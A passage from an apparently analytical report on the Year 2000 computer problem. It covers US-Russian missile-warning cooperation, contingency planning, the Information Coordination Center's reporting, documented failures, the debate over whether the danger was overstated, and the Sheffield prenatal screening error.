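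Two American weather systems for aviation failed on the night of the date change, but no country reported a serious disruption to flights. The IY2KCC was too generous when it later called the date change in aviation "glitch-free".

### The missile-warning centre in Colorado

The most serious international danger was a false alarm of a nuclear attack. Experts worried that a faulty satellite, radar or computer might falsely signal a launch, when each side had only six to ten minutes to decide whether to retaliate. Few experts thought that the date change could launch a missile.

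Missile warning systems had produced false alarms without Y2K. In 1983 sunlight reflected off clouds caused a Soviet satellite to report five American missiles, and the officer on duty correctly judged the alarm false. In January 1995 a research rocket launched from Norway looked to Russian radar operators like a missile from an American submarine. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia Watch Skies, Side by Side* (2000) reported that President Boris Yeltsin came within eight minutes of ordering a counterattack. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer, told The Washington Times (1999) that Y2K made a launch caused by a false signal more likely, although he expected the systems to fail safely. The Pentagon said there was no chance of a deadly mistake.

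Clinton and Yeltsin agreed in September 1998 to share warning data through a permanent centre in Moscow. The centre would not be ready before 2000, so the two governments planned a temporary one at Peterson Air Force Base in Colorado. Russia withdrew in protest when NATO began bombing Yugoslavia in March 1999. It resumed talks late that summer after considerable American prodding, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Joint Russian-U.S. Military Effort Reflects Ongoing Tensions*. The two defence ministers signed the agreement on 13 September, less than four months before the date change.

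From 30 December, crews of three American officers, three Russian officers and two translators watched the screens around the clock. The American air defence command inside nearby Cheyenne Mountain sent them processed data from its satellites and radars. If a missile with a range of at least 500 kilometres was launched anywhere, the crew would receive seven facts about it, including its launch time and place, its direction, and when and where it would land. If a Russian warning computer showed an attack, commanders in Moscow could telephone their officers in Colorado and ask whether the American sensors had detected it too.

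The officers saw no unexpected launches. American sensors detected three short-range Scud missiles that Russian troops fired into Chechnya, but these were below the agreed limit. Yeltsin's resignation on New Year's Eve surprised the officers more than anything they saw on their screens.

Both sides limited what they shared. The Americans supplied processed information but not the raw data. Russia supplied no electronic warning data, because its officials did not want to reveal the strengths and weaknesses of their system, a US defence official told the Los Angeles Times. Russia also dropped a proposal to put American officers in Moscow during the date change. The centre could therefore help correct a false alarm in Russia, but it offered much less protection against one in the United States, because the Americans would have had to rely on what Russian officers told them by telephone.

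### Did rivals have a reason to hold back?

The IY2KCC gave two main reasons for the cooperation. Y2K was a "common menace", so every country could save time and money by learning from the others. Countries also depended on one another, so one that repaired its own systems could still suffer if a neighbour did not. Bosch (2017) adds in *The Y2K Issue and Implications for Future International Cooperation* that governments worked together despite quite different motives and the conflicts in Kosovo and Kashmir. She was one of four independent reviewers of the IY2KCC's final report.

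Both of the centre's reasons applied especially strongly to nuclear warning systems. A false alarm could have destroyed both the United States and Russia, and neither could protect itself by repairing only its own computers. These reasons were evidently not enough to secure full cooperation, since the war over Kosovo stopped the talks for months and Russia still withheld its data when they resumed.

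Civilian cooperation was easier because those who helped gave up little. British Telecommunications told foreign telephone companies what it had learned about faulty equipment. It lost no obvious advantage, and it needed their networks to carry its customers' calls. A method for finding two-digit years was no more useful to a rival than to anyone else, and a rival that failed to use it might cause problems in other countries. Countries that compete to lead in a technology, as they do in AI, could have more reason to keep such knowledge to themselves.

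Governments were more careful with information about their own weaknesses than with repair methods, which even rivals had little reason to hide. A country that admitted it was behind on repairs could lose investors and tourists, and the IY2KCC reports that financial markets briefly reflected doubts about emerging economies in the third quarter of 1999. Russia's secrecy about its warning system, the closed session at the UN and the confidential airport data all fit this pattern.

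### How outsiders judged other countries

This reticence was one reason foreign assessments were so poor. In July 1999 the US State Department's inspector general rated about half of 161 countries as at medium or high risk of Y2K failures in telecommunications, energy or transport. Williams-Bridgers (1999), in *The Year 2000 Computer Problem*, repeated those ratings to the Senate in October. James Bond, a World Bank director, predicted that 1 January would "unleash a chain of problems that will touch everyone on the planet", but no country suffered a serious national disruption.

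The ratings described risk rather than predicting failures, and many countries made repairs after July. Outsiders also knew surprisingly little about the systems they were rating. Matt Hotle of the consultancy Gartner Group later admitted that the forecasts had relied largely on anecdotes because "we didn't know what technology was there", according to *Worldwide Y2k Rings In With No Major Glitches*, a news report reposted by the Cult Education Institute. In Nigeria, for example, most government offices worked by hand, and electricity and telephones failed so often that Y2K was unlikely to make a noticeable difference.

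American travel advice had similar faults. Williams-Bridgers, the State Department's inspector general, reviewed the Y2K information the department had published on 29 countries and found that only 13 of the notices were specific enough to help a traveller decide whether to go. The notice on Indonesia warned of a possible long power cut in Jakarta, but her staff had visited the electricity company in August and learned that it had been repairing its systems and had nearly 80% more generating capacity than it needed.

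The Senate committee called the low level of disruption abroad "somewhat surprising" and gave several explanations besides the lack of information. Countries that started late had repaired more in the last two months of 1999 than outsiders realised. Multinational companies had pressed their host countries to prepare. In other places, extra staff and manual methods had worked better than expected.

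The IY2KCC did better. From September 1999 it predicted few if any serious disruptions and no nuclear safety incidents, and it correctly expected trouble with medical devices and government services. It relied on national coordinators, whose forecasts it found almost always more accurate than outsiders'. It argued that coordinators had reason to be cautious because the public would hold them responsible if they promised too much. People who depended directly on a foreign system could also judge it well. When others worried about Russian gas supplies, Finland's gas company, which bought all its gas from Russia, correctly said the supplies would continue.

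Few systems failed, so optimistic forecasts proved right whether or not they were based on testing. A coordinator who had tested a country's systems and one who had only hoped for the best would both have correctly predicted few failures.

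## Preparing for failures and monitoring the date change

On 4 November 1999 Koskinen told Congress that the main electricity, telephone, payment and transport systems would keep working through the date change, but that "not every system will be fixed". Organisations therefore needed plans in case their own repairs failed or their partners had made none.

### Working without the computers

GAO published a contingency planning guide in August 1998 to help agencies maintain a minimum level of service, which meant deciding in advance what work staff could do without their usual computers. OMB adopted the guide and in May 1999 told agencies to submit summaries of their plans. In October, GAO published a second guide, for the first days of 2000, which advised organisations to open a command centre, inspect their buildings and test essential work soon after midnight. Because 1 January was a Saturday,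 most offices had two days to find faults before they reopened.

Some of the plans were simple. Florida and Kentucky, which let unemployed people claim benefits by telephone, had given them paper forms in advance. On 3 January the telephone systems could not process claims from people who had earned money in 1999. GAO reports that about 100 people in Florida and fewer than 50 in Kentucky were told to post the forms instead. Florida corrected its system the next day and Kentucky by 7 January.

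Working by hand was harder when the work was complicated or went on for long. A power station in Kazakhstan had no money to replace its faulty systems, so from 1 January its staff ran one process manually, controlling 250 devices at every power unit. This caused "certain difficulties", according to the country's report. Guam processed food stamps and five other welfare programmes by hand because their new systems were late. A small island could do this for a while, but Medicare handled too many claims to process them by hand.

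Air traffic controllers already had practice with manual procedures because, as Bruce McConnell of the IY2KCC pointed out, they changed to them whenever they lost power or radar. Other staff held drills. In September 1999, about 400 of California's 500 hospitals took part in an exercise that included 200 imaginary casualties from a collapsed roof. According to California Healthline's *Y2K*, the biggest problem was a failure of the computer system that displayed free beds across five counties, and officials worked from printed lists.

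The telephone industry and the government prepared together at the National Coordinating Center for Telecommunications, a federal office that handles telephone emergencies. *Y2K Bug Doesn't Infect NS/EP Telecommunications* (Barrett, 2000) reports that officials expected New Year's greetings to crowd the telephone network even if every computer worked, so they issued more than 7,650 cards that gave emergency workers' calls priority. They also put 312 radio stations, run by 36 organisations, on standby in case the telephones failed. The centre's staff had trained since April to deal with several failures at once in different countries, because their usual emergencies were local ones such as earthquakes and hurricanes.

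Many companies had technicians on site at midnight. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem thought these extra staff, along with manual operation, had prevented some failures because people could deal with problems quickly. Nigeria disconnected telephone companies that were not compliant as a precaution.

Reserve supplies were a harder problem. Many manufacturers kept almost no stock, and a representative of the National Association of Manufacturers said that lorries had to arrive at the loading dock within a window of only 15 to 30 minutes. A firm could protect itself by ordering extra parts, but if thousands of firms did so in the same month, they could cause the shortage they feared. Households could cause similar shortages by stocking up on food, fuel and cash.

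### Informing the public without causing hoarding

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which leads the US response to disasters, told families to prepare as they would for a winter storm, by storing water, canned food and battery-powered torches. The advice was sensible because people knew roughly how much they needed for a storm, and the supplies would be useful even if Y2K caused no trouble. FEMA's director, James Witt, said the public often ignored such advice but was paying attention this time.

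Cash was more sensitive, because banks keep only a small part of their deposits as banknotes. If each of roughly 100 million American households had withdrawn an extra $500, banks would have needed another $50 billion in notes. The Federal Reserve stocked more banknotes and offered banks a temporary source of loans. Greenspan spoke publicly about how well prepared industry and the markets were, and the Senate committee credited him with discouraging people from stockpiling goods or selling their investments. A rural bank in the Philippines had to declare a holiday to stop mass withdrawals.

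The Council worried that a warning strong enough to get firms to act would also frighten the public. According to GAO, it ran a free telephone line and a website in addition to publishing surveys and holding public meetings. The telephone line received an average of 15,000 calls a month. The website averaged over 45,000 hits a week, rising to more than 3 million during the date change.

By November 1999, officials were mainly trying to reassure people. CBS News' *Clinton Y2K Concerns* reported that Clinton expected "no major national breakdowns" but still had concerns about some other preparations. Koskinen's warning that some systems would not be fixed made this reassurance safer, because a minor failure on 1 January, such as a broken cash register, would not contradict it.

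Senator Bennett recalled that nobody listened to his committee's first warnings, that it was later criticised for not being "apocalyptic", and that reporters often tried to get alarming statements from him. Koskinen had trouble convincing people that the repairs were making progress, but said afterwards that the public had not overreacted. It is hard to know how much the Council's campaign contributed to this calm, because nobody can say how many people would have hoarded without it.

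### How the ICC gathered reports

If something went wrong, the President, the press and the public would want to know how far it had spread. The ICC, led by retired lieutenant general Peter Kind, was responsible for collecting that information. In August 1999 it had a little over 20 staff and planned to have 40 by the end of the year, according to Route Fifty's *On New Year's Eve, he'll be at the epicenter of Y2K action* (1999). Contractors and officials on loan from other agencies raised the total to between 175 and 200 for the date change.

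The ICC mostly used existing reporting channels for hurricanes and other disasters, and the Council's sector working groups supplied the industry contacts.

| Reports on | How they reached the ICC |
|---|---|
| Federal agencies | 22 of the 24 largest used the ICC's computer system; the Defense Department used a secure line, and the State Department reported orally and shared its embassies' assessments |
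| States and towns | States entered reports, which FEMA's ten regional centres reviewed; about 750 localities also used the system |
| Private industry | Eleven industry bodies collected reports from their sectors and worked with six federal organisations |
| Other countries | Embassies, US military bases and the IY2KCC's status website |

Before the date change, ICC staff had to work out how often computers failed on an ordinary day. Nextgov's *Center gives global view of Y2K problems* (1999) explains that they needed this baseline to distinguish Y2K failures from normal ones. A half-hour power cut in Carson City, Nevada, for example, would have attracted little notice in any other week.

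For example, a power company was meant to report an electricity failure to NERC, the industry's reliability body, which had people at the Department of Energy's emergency centre. Staff there would judge how serious the failure was, and NERC and the department would each enter a report in the ICC's system. At the ICC, the energy desk would compare these reports with news stories and telephone the department about anything unclear. It would then write a summary for Koskinen and Kind, and Koskinen would tell the press.

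Each organisation rated its own condition as green if it was normal, yellow if an incident had reduced its capacity or service, and red if the reduction was significant, whether or not Y2K was the cause. Between 28 December and 7 January, organisations had to report twice a day and whenever their condition changed significantly.

The ICC used reporting by exception. It assumed that each sector was green and asked for details only about incidents that might change that rating. This spared its small staff from having to read reports of minor errors, such as misprinted dates.

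The desks also checked rumours. When a website reported that a hospital's dispensing system had failed, a health official at the ICC asked the Food and Drug Administration to investigate, and the agency found the report was false.

### No power to decide

The ICC did not repair systems or direct anyone else to do so. *DoD Helps Governmentwide Preparations for Y2K Main Event* (Stone, 1999) quotes Commander Randy Lovdahl, the Defense Department's main representative there, as saying that agencies were expected to solve their problems "at the lowest possible level". In a disaster, FEMA would have led the response as it would after a hurricane. But many senior officials were in the ICC's building, and the Senate committee thought this would have made communication much faster in a crisis.

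This division of work was sensible. A power company knew how to restart its own plant, and staff in Washington would only have delayed it by requiring approval for each step. But nobody learned how well the arrangement would have worked if several sectors had suffered serious failures at the same time and needed the same generators or technicians.

The ICC planned a full stress test of the reporting system for the first week of December 1999, which left very little time to correct faults. The committee mentions problems with the system during that month's exercise but doesn't describe them. It also criticises the late start in organising the centre. GAO observers at the ICC and all ten of FEMA's regional centres found that reporting generally worked as expected during the date change.

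The telephone industry's separate reporting system also worked. It received nearly 260 status reports around New Year, and the companies shared only three reports of Y2K trouble, two of them from abroad. The system's only failure was a five-minute outage on 3 January, caused by a conflict while it was copying data to a backup tape.

### What the reports missed

Private firms did not have to report, and on 3 January Koskinen said some were probably having minor computer problems without telling the ICC. Kind had encouraged organisations to add remarks about small faults, but only some did. Information from abroad was even more limited, because embassies could see whether the lights and telephones worked but could not check with every company that provided these services.

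The colours also worked much better for failures that people noticed than for those they didn't. A hospital with no power would be marked yellow or red, but the British hospitals that gave pregnant women wrong test results would have stayed green, because nobody there knew about the errors.

Gartner Group expected Y2K problems to peak in mid-2000 and some to last until 2003, since many programs ran only at the end of a quarter or year. The ICC ended full operations on 7 January, but it collected daily e-mails from agencies until the end of the month and resumed full operations for leap day. It kept 30 staff through January, according to Route Fifty's *Agency IT chiefs exhale as systems sail into 2000* (2000).

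### What failed

The first significant American failures came before midnight in Washington. Many aviation and military systems run on Greenwich Mean Time, which reached 2000 at 7 p.m. on the US East Coast. Soon afterwards, one of the Defense Department's satellite intelligence systems stopped producing usable information. The satellite was working, but the ground station that processed its data had failed.

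These are some of the better-documented failures described by GAO, with the Medicare total from its later report.

| System | What went wrong | How long it lasted | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| US intelligence satellite system | Ground station could not process data | Until 3 January | Used backup procedures that met the most urgent needs |
| Wind-shear alerts at eight US sites | Systems displayed an error and stopped | 5 minutes to 2 hours 12 minutes | Restarted them; there was no backup |
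| Medicare payments through one bank | Communication software failed | 3 to 6 January | Sent the transactions on diskettes by overnight post |
| Medicare claims | At least 50,475 arrived dated 1900 or 2099 | Claims counted to mid-February | Returned them and told providers to upgrade |
| Navajo Nation police dispatch | Seven of eight servers failed | Until 19 January | Dispatched by hand |
| Messages between two banks in Sudan | Communication software failed | Two days | Repaired the software |

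The diskettes kept Medicare within its 30-day payment limit, but at least $50 million reached hospitals and other providers a day late. In two weeks, one contractor also received about 11,000 claims with impossible dates, which it corrected electronically. Medicare's managers told it to stop because they did not want anyone to change a claim without the provider's agreement, which could create a legal problem.

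The Federal Reserve had a small failure on 3 January, when its Chicago bank could not pass on nearly $700,000 in tax payments that 68 banks had arranged through an automated telephone service. It handled about $5 billion in tax payments that day, so the fault affected roughly one dollar in 7,000. Staff corrected the fault overnight and recorded the payments as if they had arrived on time.

Failures abroad were also mostly short. In Britain, about 5% of the card terminals supplied by banks rejected valid cards before New Year, and most of these were working again by the morning of 30 December. Hong Kong's police needed ten days to repair their breath-testing instruments. The Senate committee published a long list of such cases but could not verify each one or confirm that Y2K had caused it.

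### Repaired and unrepaired systems

Many of the failures with a known cause occurred in systems that nobody had repaired. The most widespread involved a program that small shops and mail-order firms used to process credit cards. Its maker said it had warned users in February 1999 to upgrade, but more than 7,000 had not done so. After 1 January the program charged customers repeatedly for the same purchase, producing over 470,000 duplicate transactions.

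The card companies then refused to settle payments for these merchants until they upgraded, a step the Council could not take. This put more pressure on merchants than a letter about the year 2000, because they could not go long without being paid. By 19 January, more than 5,800 had upgraded.

Unrepaired systems also caused most of the misdated Medicare claims and the manual work in Guam and Kazakhstan, where the owners knew about the fault but had run out of time or money.

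Repaired systems also failed. In late 1999 the White House's *11th Quarterly Report* declared the air traffic control system ready. The Federal Aviation Administration had finished most of its systems in June and then done more tests. But the wind-shear alerts stopped, and so did the weather display that sent out data for 2010. A contractor reloaded the display's software within ten minutes, and all the affected stations were normal again in about two hours. The satellite ground station is harder to classify because GAO's account gives the location of the fault but not the earlier repairs or tests.

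Some problems came from the repairs. At the Oak Ridge nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, one part of a system that tracks nuclear material began naming its files with a four-digit year, while the part that transferred the files still expected two digits. Staff found the mismatch in a planned test over the New Year weekend and moved the data on magnetic tape instead.

The committee lists other examples. Manatee County in Florida sent 20,000 customers their utility bills a month late after changes meant to prevent Y2K errors. A telephone company had to reprint the government pages of Milwaukee's directory because its updated software had filled them with mistakes. In Charlotte, North Carolina, the emergency telephone system broke down on 29 December during Y2K tests.

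The record is too incomplete to show what share of the failures each group had. Large organisations had more reason to report a failure, and a shop that fixed its accounts over a weekend probably told nobody. But the known cases fit the earlier surveys, which had found small businesses and health care providers furthest behind in their preparations.

### The closing of the ICC

In July 1999 Senator Bennett asked whether it was wise to spend $40 million to $50 million on the Information Coordination Center (ICC) when it would operate so briefly. Federal officials assured him that the money was also an investment in watching for attacks on the nation's computers, according to Government Executive's *Feds draw lessons for computer security from Y2K* (1999). That October GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (1999) noted that the people setting up the ICC were dealing with questions relevant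 to such attacks, including how much data to collect and how to summarise it.

OMB nevertheless closed the centre in spring 2000. Katzen, by then an adviser to OMB's director, said this had been the plan all along, according to Route Fifty's *Y2K center closes; calls for IT security site go unheeded* (2000). A senior administration official called the decision shortsighted. Three contractors that had worked on the centre offered to pay its running costs, but OMB gave FEMA most of the equipment, including 300 computers and 12 videoconferencing systems.

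In June, Kind said that the government had missed a "golden opportunity" to work the same way on other threats, according to Dorobek's *Y2K center director laments what might have been*. Kind was defending his own centre, but he had a good case. More than 400 people in 56 states and territories had trained to use the ICC's reporting system, and agencies, states and companies that rarely worked together had done so in one room. FEMA could not preserve those working relationships just by storing the computers.

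OMB's position was also reasonable. The ICC relied on officials lent by their agencies for a few weeks, who could not wait indefinitely for an emergency. A permanent centre would have needed its own staff and budget, even in years when nothing happened.

Parts of the arrangement survived. FEMA received the reporting system and, together with the states, considered using it for other disasters. Federal and state technology managers informally agreed to keep cooperating. In Congress, supporters of the proposed Cyber Security Information Act of 2000 used the 1998 Y2K disclosure law as a model for protecting companies that shared information about computer security.

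The government also took a similar sector-by-sector approach to protecting essential services from attack. A presidential directive of May 1998 (PDD 63) had already assigned federal agencies to work with particular industries, so this approach was not simply a product of Y2K. Some of those industries later set up Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, where companies and the government could exchange warnings about threats and weaknesses. By mid-June 2000, finance and telecommunications each had one, and officials expected several more by the end of the year.

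The telecommunications centre had the most direct link with the Y2K watch. On 1 March 2000 the National Coordinating Center for Telecommunications took on this role and began adapting its Y2K database to handle reports of network intrusions. Its manager, Bernie Farrell, told Barrett that his staff had planned for the new task while building the database. They had let companies report anonymously and choose what to share with whom, to show that the system could be trusted with confidential information after the date change.

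## Judging whether a disaster was averted or the danger overstated

On 18 January 2000, while the ICC was still collecting daily e-mails about failures, a government interviewer asked Koskinen whether small repairs after the date change would have been enough. According to the US Department of State's *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), he replied that many organisations had improvised at the end and come through well, but that those with large computer systems could not have done so.

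The quiet January could not settle the question, because both sides expected it. If the repairs had removed a serious danger, few systems would fail, and if the danger had always been small, few would fail anyway. Suppose a quiet January had a 90% chance in the first case and a 95% chance in the second. Someone who had thought the two explanations equally likely should then have put the chance that the danger was overstated at

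0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) = 51%

which is hardly a change from 50%.

People who had predicted serious failures in spite of the repairs were proved wrong in January 2000. The investment bank economist Yardeni had put the chance of a recession in 2000 or 2001 at 70%, according to Dataquest's *Y2K Is Worse Than Anyone Thought*. The United States did have a recession in 2001, but not because computers misread dates. About a year before the date change, the Christian Science Monitor's *A tech-linked world faces 'Y2K'* printed a forecast that half of Japan's companies and 15% of American ones would suffer a mission-critical failure. Nobody reported failures on anything like that scale. Other forecasters had been calmer, and the US Department of Commerce's *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* (1999) described predictions that ranged from mild to severe.

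To learn more, one has to compare countries, firms or periods in which the amount of repair differed.

### What the repairs cost

The most common figures for spending on the Year 2000 problem are $100 billion in the United States, including $8.5 billion by the federal government, and $200 billion by private organisations worldwide. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem lists several others, including two from the market research firm International Data Corporation (IDC).

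| Spending covered | Estimate | Given by |
|---|---|---|
| US federal government | $8.34 billion | OMB |
| United States | $100 billion | Commerce Department |
| United States | $134 billion | IDC |
| United States | $150–225 billion | Gartner Group |
| Private organisations worldwide | $200 billion | IY2KCC |
| World | $320 billion | IDC |
| World | $500 billion | A Newsweek journalist |

Only the federal figure is based on anything like accounts. Koskinen told his interviewer that officials reached the $200 billion by doubling American spending of about $100 billion, because that was probably close to half of the world's total. He meant all spending, while the IY2KCC gives the same number for private organisations alone.

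It is also unclear what counted as a Y2K cost. Enterprise Systems Journal's *Sooner or Later, It Adds up to Real Money* (1998) reports IDC's finding that Y2K would take about 3% of the world's spending on information technology between 1995 and 2001, and that companies were finding the money by postponing other projects. Many also replaced old systems that they would have replaced two or three years later anyway. If a firm spent $10 million on a new system two years early, and could have earned 8% a year on the money, Y2K really cost it

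$10 million × (1 − 1/1.08²) = $1.4 million

although its accounts might show the full $10 million. The delay to other projects was a real cost too, and the totals leave it out. The computer scientist Peter Neumann, in *A Tale of Two Thousands*, welcomed the chance to get rid of obsolete systems but thought that some owners had bought new hardware when a software repair would have been enough.

### Quiggin's argument

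John Quiggin, an economist at the University of Queensland, made the fullest case that the danger was overstated. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), he argues that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K was wasted. He thinks the evidence available in early 1999 already justified a cheaper policy called fix on failure, which means repairing systems only after they fail. He made an exception for a few mission-critical systems that had to run continuously. He had published his scepticism in an Australian newspaper in September 1999, before the outcome was known.

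Much of his evidence comes from countries and organisations that did little to prepare. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. Britain's Taskforce 2000 advised travellers to stay away from Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around New Year, but nothing serious happened there. Small firms and schools that had made no repairs reopened in January with few problems. Many organisations had also begun their fiscal year 2000 during 1999, so their accounting systems had to handle the new year months early, and nobody reported a critical failure.

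Quiggin also had engineering reasons for doubt. He argued that computers fail all the time, so organisations know how to cope. Where a failure would be intolerable, designers add independent controls or make the equipment fail safely, as when a level-crossing gate drops if it loses power. He thought that embedded chips could hardly depend on the correct date, because changing a battery would reset the date. He also thought that earlier leap years must have caused many date errors, all apparently too minor to report. However, at least one such error was serious enough to shut down the aluminium plant at the end of 1996.

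Quiggin attributes the spending to managers' lopsided incentives. A manager who recommended fixing systems only after they failed would get little credit for the savings and a lot of blame if something broke. Repairing everything was safer for the manager, because a quiet January would look like success. The fear of lawsuits made this worse, and Quiggin thinks it helps explain why English-speaking countries, where such lawsuits are more common, worried most.

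Koskinen, on the other side of the dispute, described the same pressure. He said that after a serious failure, no manager could have answered, "Look how much money I saved by not fixing it right." In *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States*, the Commerce Department expected firms with few competitors to copy one another's precautions, and regulated firms and government agencies, which could pass on their costs, to try to find and fix every fault. Organisations would therefore have spent heavily even if the danger was small, so the amount they spent is poor evidence of how serious it was. But the same incentives could also have existed if the danger was real.

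### The faults that testers found

The best evidence against Quiggin comes from tests. Thomas lists faults they uncovered that were much more serious than the misprinted dates, or little more, that we would expect if the danger had been trivial. Britain's Ministry of Defence discovered a fault that would have made its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles inoperable. The US Coast Guard found errors that could have made ships lose steering control. BP Exploration found an error on its oil platforms that would have caused significant disruption, and told its consultants that this discovery alone justified its whole Y2K programme. Visa found that 10% of card machines could not handle cards that expired after 1999.

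Koskinen's examples were mostly large business systems. Los Angeles County estimated that about 60% of its "intelligent systems" would have stopped, leaving it unable to pay benefits or its own staff. He believed the New York Stock Exchange could not have opened on 3 January if everyone had stopped work on the problem two years before the date change.

These cases show that there were serious faults to repair, but they are weaker evidence of how much damage the repairs prevented, because a failed test does not show how quickly staff could have restored the system in January. The people reporting them also had a stake in whether the danger was judged real. Koskinen had directed the American effort, and the consultants who found BP's error worked for Thomas. Owners were also more likely to talk about alarming faults than about controllers that passed.

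Thomas nevertheless concedes that people exaggerated the threat to some extent. Some were suppliers and consultants with something to sell, and others thought they had to exaggerate to get anyone to act.

### Countries that spent little

If unrepaired systems were dangerous, countries that spent less should have suffered more, after allowing for how much they used computers. If the danger was overstated, spending should have made little difference. The International Y2K Cooperation Center tried to make that allowance with a spending index. Since nobody had counted the computers in each country, it divided Y2K spending in 1999 by the number of telephone lines. For Italy this gave

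$2.5 billion / 26 million lines = about $97 a line

The index of spending per line was about $195 for the United States. Among 50 countries, it ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria, and none had a serious national disruption. At first sight, this seems to strongly support Quiggin, because Sweden spent about 160 times as much per line as Bulgaria for much the same result.

The number of telephones in a country is a crude proxy for its use of computers. Koskinen pointed out that power and telephone systems in many developing countries used analogue controls, which had gauges instead of digital readouts and were at little risk. The IY2KCC found that countries with more telephones per person also spent more on Y2K per telephone, and took this as a sign that their connected systems needed more work. Richer countries may also have spent more freely.

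Italy is a better test. Quiggin rightly calls it "absurd" to suggest that Italy had too few computers to be at risk, but Italy did repair some of its systems. In 1999 it spent half as much per telephone line as the United States. The gap over the whole period was probably wider, because Italy started late and the United States had done much of its work before 1999. By Quiggin's own account, Italy confined its repairs to critical systems, so its quiet January is good evidence for the policy he recommends, which is to repair those systems and watch the rest. It is little evidence of what would have happened if Italian banks had done nothing. Neither is the public's ignorance of the bug, since the banks' programmers may have known all about it.

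Low spending also does not prove that owners ignored the fault. The clock changes that the Senate committee found to be common abroad cost very little but prevented failures in January.

The IY2KCC's main explanation was that late starters used tools and test results that others had paid for. Koskinen's favourite example is lifts. In about 1997, people assumed that lifts might stop. Roughly a year of testing showed that they had no problem, so nobody else needed to check them. In mid-1999 the American chemical manufacturers' association and the Environmental Protection Agency published a brochure listing the few systems in a chemical plant that were at risk.

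Quiggin doubts this explanation, because the official account was that owners needed to check vast numbers of individual devices. He also asks why Australia should not have waited and copied others, as Italy did. Waiting would have been sensible for many Australian offices, but somebody had to do the first tests, and large banks needed several years to work through millions of lines of code. Koskinen thought that if everyone had waited until early 1999, the banks would never have finished.

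### An estimate of the waste

IDC used a similar comparison to estimate the overspending. It interviewed 10,000 organisations in 17 countries and looked at what had happened in Russia, Bulgaria and Vietnam, which had prepared less. It concluded that the world had overspent by $66 billion to $76 billion, up to $41 billion of it in the United States, according to Accountancy Age's *World has massively overspent on millennium bug ‘hype tax’, claim researchers*.

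In *Y2K 'hype' cost billions say researchers*, Barton reports that Basil Logan, who chaired New Zealand's Y2K commission, replied that the three countries depended much less on technology than New Zealand or Britain did. Logan also compared the complaint to regretting a fire insurance premium because the house had not burned down. His first objection is better, because a householder whose house is still standing can reasonably ask whether the premium was too high for the risk.

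The Y2K specialist Leon Kappelman gave another reply in the news report *Execs back Y2K spending all the way*. He said that about 25% of all computer projects "fail to deliver anything", so IDC's figure was below the normal rate of waste. The arithmetic is correct, since a quarter of $320 billion is $80 billion, but waste on other projects does not justify waste on Y2K.

IDC estimated that the world had spent $320 billion and that $70 billion of it, about 22%, was wasted. That is far less than Quiggin suggested when he claimed that most of the money was wasted.

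### Small firms and schools

More than 40% of American small businesses had planned to do nothing about the Year 2000 problem. If the fault usually stopped a business from working, there would have been an obvious wave of closures in January 2000, but there was none.

Smaller failures were easy to miss. The Senate committee noted that companies and countries had no incentive to report a problem they could fix, and thought the full extent of the failures would probably never be known. In its final report, which Quiggin quotes, the Council gave the same reason for the lack of reports from small firms. In surveys before the date change, over 70% of companies said they had already had Y2K faults, but the public had heard about almost none of them.

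Quiggin uses the same survey against the Council. He argues that if so many firms could correct their faults without anyone noticing, fix on failure had worked. This argument is convincing for firms with simple systems. Under-reporting does not weaken it, because a failure too small to report was usually too small to justify an expensive search beforehand. The argument is less convincing for large companies, which may have corrected their early faults quickly because they already had Y2K staff at work.

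Anderson had reached a similar conclusion in December 1999, before the outcome was known, when he reported on a survey of Cambridge University. Its 150 or so departments, institutes and colleges did work ranging from treating patients to running particle accelerators and aircraft. Staff had found many faults, but none that would have seriously harmed the university's work if left until January. If an electronic door lock failed, someone could fit an ordinary one in half an hour. Anderson's laboratory wrote only 200 to 300 cheques a month and could do that by hand. One department asked for a new microwave oven, and some wanted to replace computers that others planned to keep by resetting the date.

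He concluded that the average small business owner who was doing nothing was behaving rationally. This was true partly because others were making repairs. Manufacturers had supplied repairs for all of the university's expensive equipment that needed them, and the university still depended on outside companies for electricity and industrial gases. A shop could leave its own till alone if its bank and power company had repaired their systems. No computerised economy reached January 2000 with banks and power companies that had also waited.

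### The fiscal year 2000

Quiggin's argument about fiscal years is ingenious because it uses a forecast by people who took Y2K very seriously. Quiggin (2004), in an earlier version of *The Y2K scare*, cites Gartner Group's estimate that 35% of failures would occur in 1999, 10% on 1 January 2000 and 55% later that year. There should then have been

(10 + 55) / 35 = 1.9

failures in 2000 for each one in 1999. Since nobody had reported a failure of a critical system in 1999, he argued that the best estimate for 2000 was also zero, even if all further repairs stopped.

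If the danger was still serious in mid-1999, accounting systems should have been failing as organisations entered the new fiscal year. They were not, which was good evidence that the danger to accounting systems was no longer serious after several years of repairs. It does not show that the repairs were unnecessary. It is also weak evidence about plant controllers and weather displays, which use calendar dates and had not yet reached 2000.

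A count of zero also leaves some uncertainty. If failures are independent and the expected number is λ, the chance of seeing none is e^(−λ), which falls to 5% when λ is 3. A record of no critical failures in 1999 was therefore compatible with an expected number of up to about three that year, and so with an expected five or six in 2000. That would be far short of a national collapse, so Quiggin's conclusion largely holds for accounting systems. The calculation is less reliable for systems that share a fault, because they may all fail together.

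### The prenatal tests in Sheffield

The wrong results given to pregnant women in England are the most serious known harm from Y2K, and they complicate both the view that a disaster was averted and the view that the danger was overstated. *Error handling in NHS screening programmes*, a doctoral thesis by Chozos, reconstructs the events from the official inquiry.

PathLAN, the program at fault, ran at the Northern General Hospital in Sheffield, whose laboratory also served other hospitals. It estimated the risk of Down's syndrome from blood measurements and the mother's age, which it got wrong after the date change. A member of the laboratory's staff had tested the program for Y2K problems only weeks earlier.

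In mid-January a senior nurse at another hospital noticed that too few women were getting high-risk results, and telephoned the laboratory. She then found a woman with a low-risk result whose age alone should have put her in the high-risk group. When she reported this, the laboratory asked the colleague who had done the Y2K test, who said everything was fine. Nobody recorded the complaint. In April and May a midwife at a third hospital telephoned several times with the same concern and finally wrote a letter.

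Soon afterwards, laboratory staff corrected two wrong dates of birth in the system and saw that the calculated risks did not change. An audit confirmed that there were far too few high-risk results. The program's author then logged in and, within 37 minutes, found and corrected the fault.

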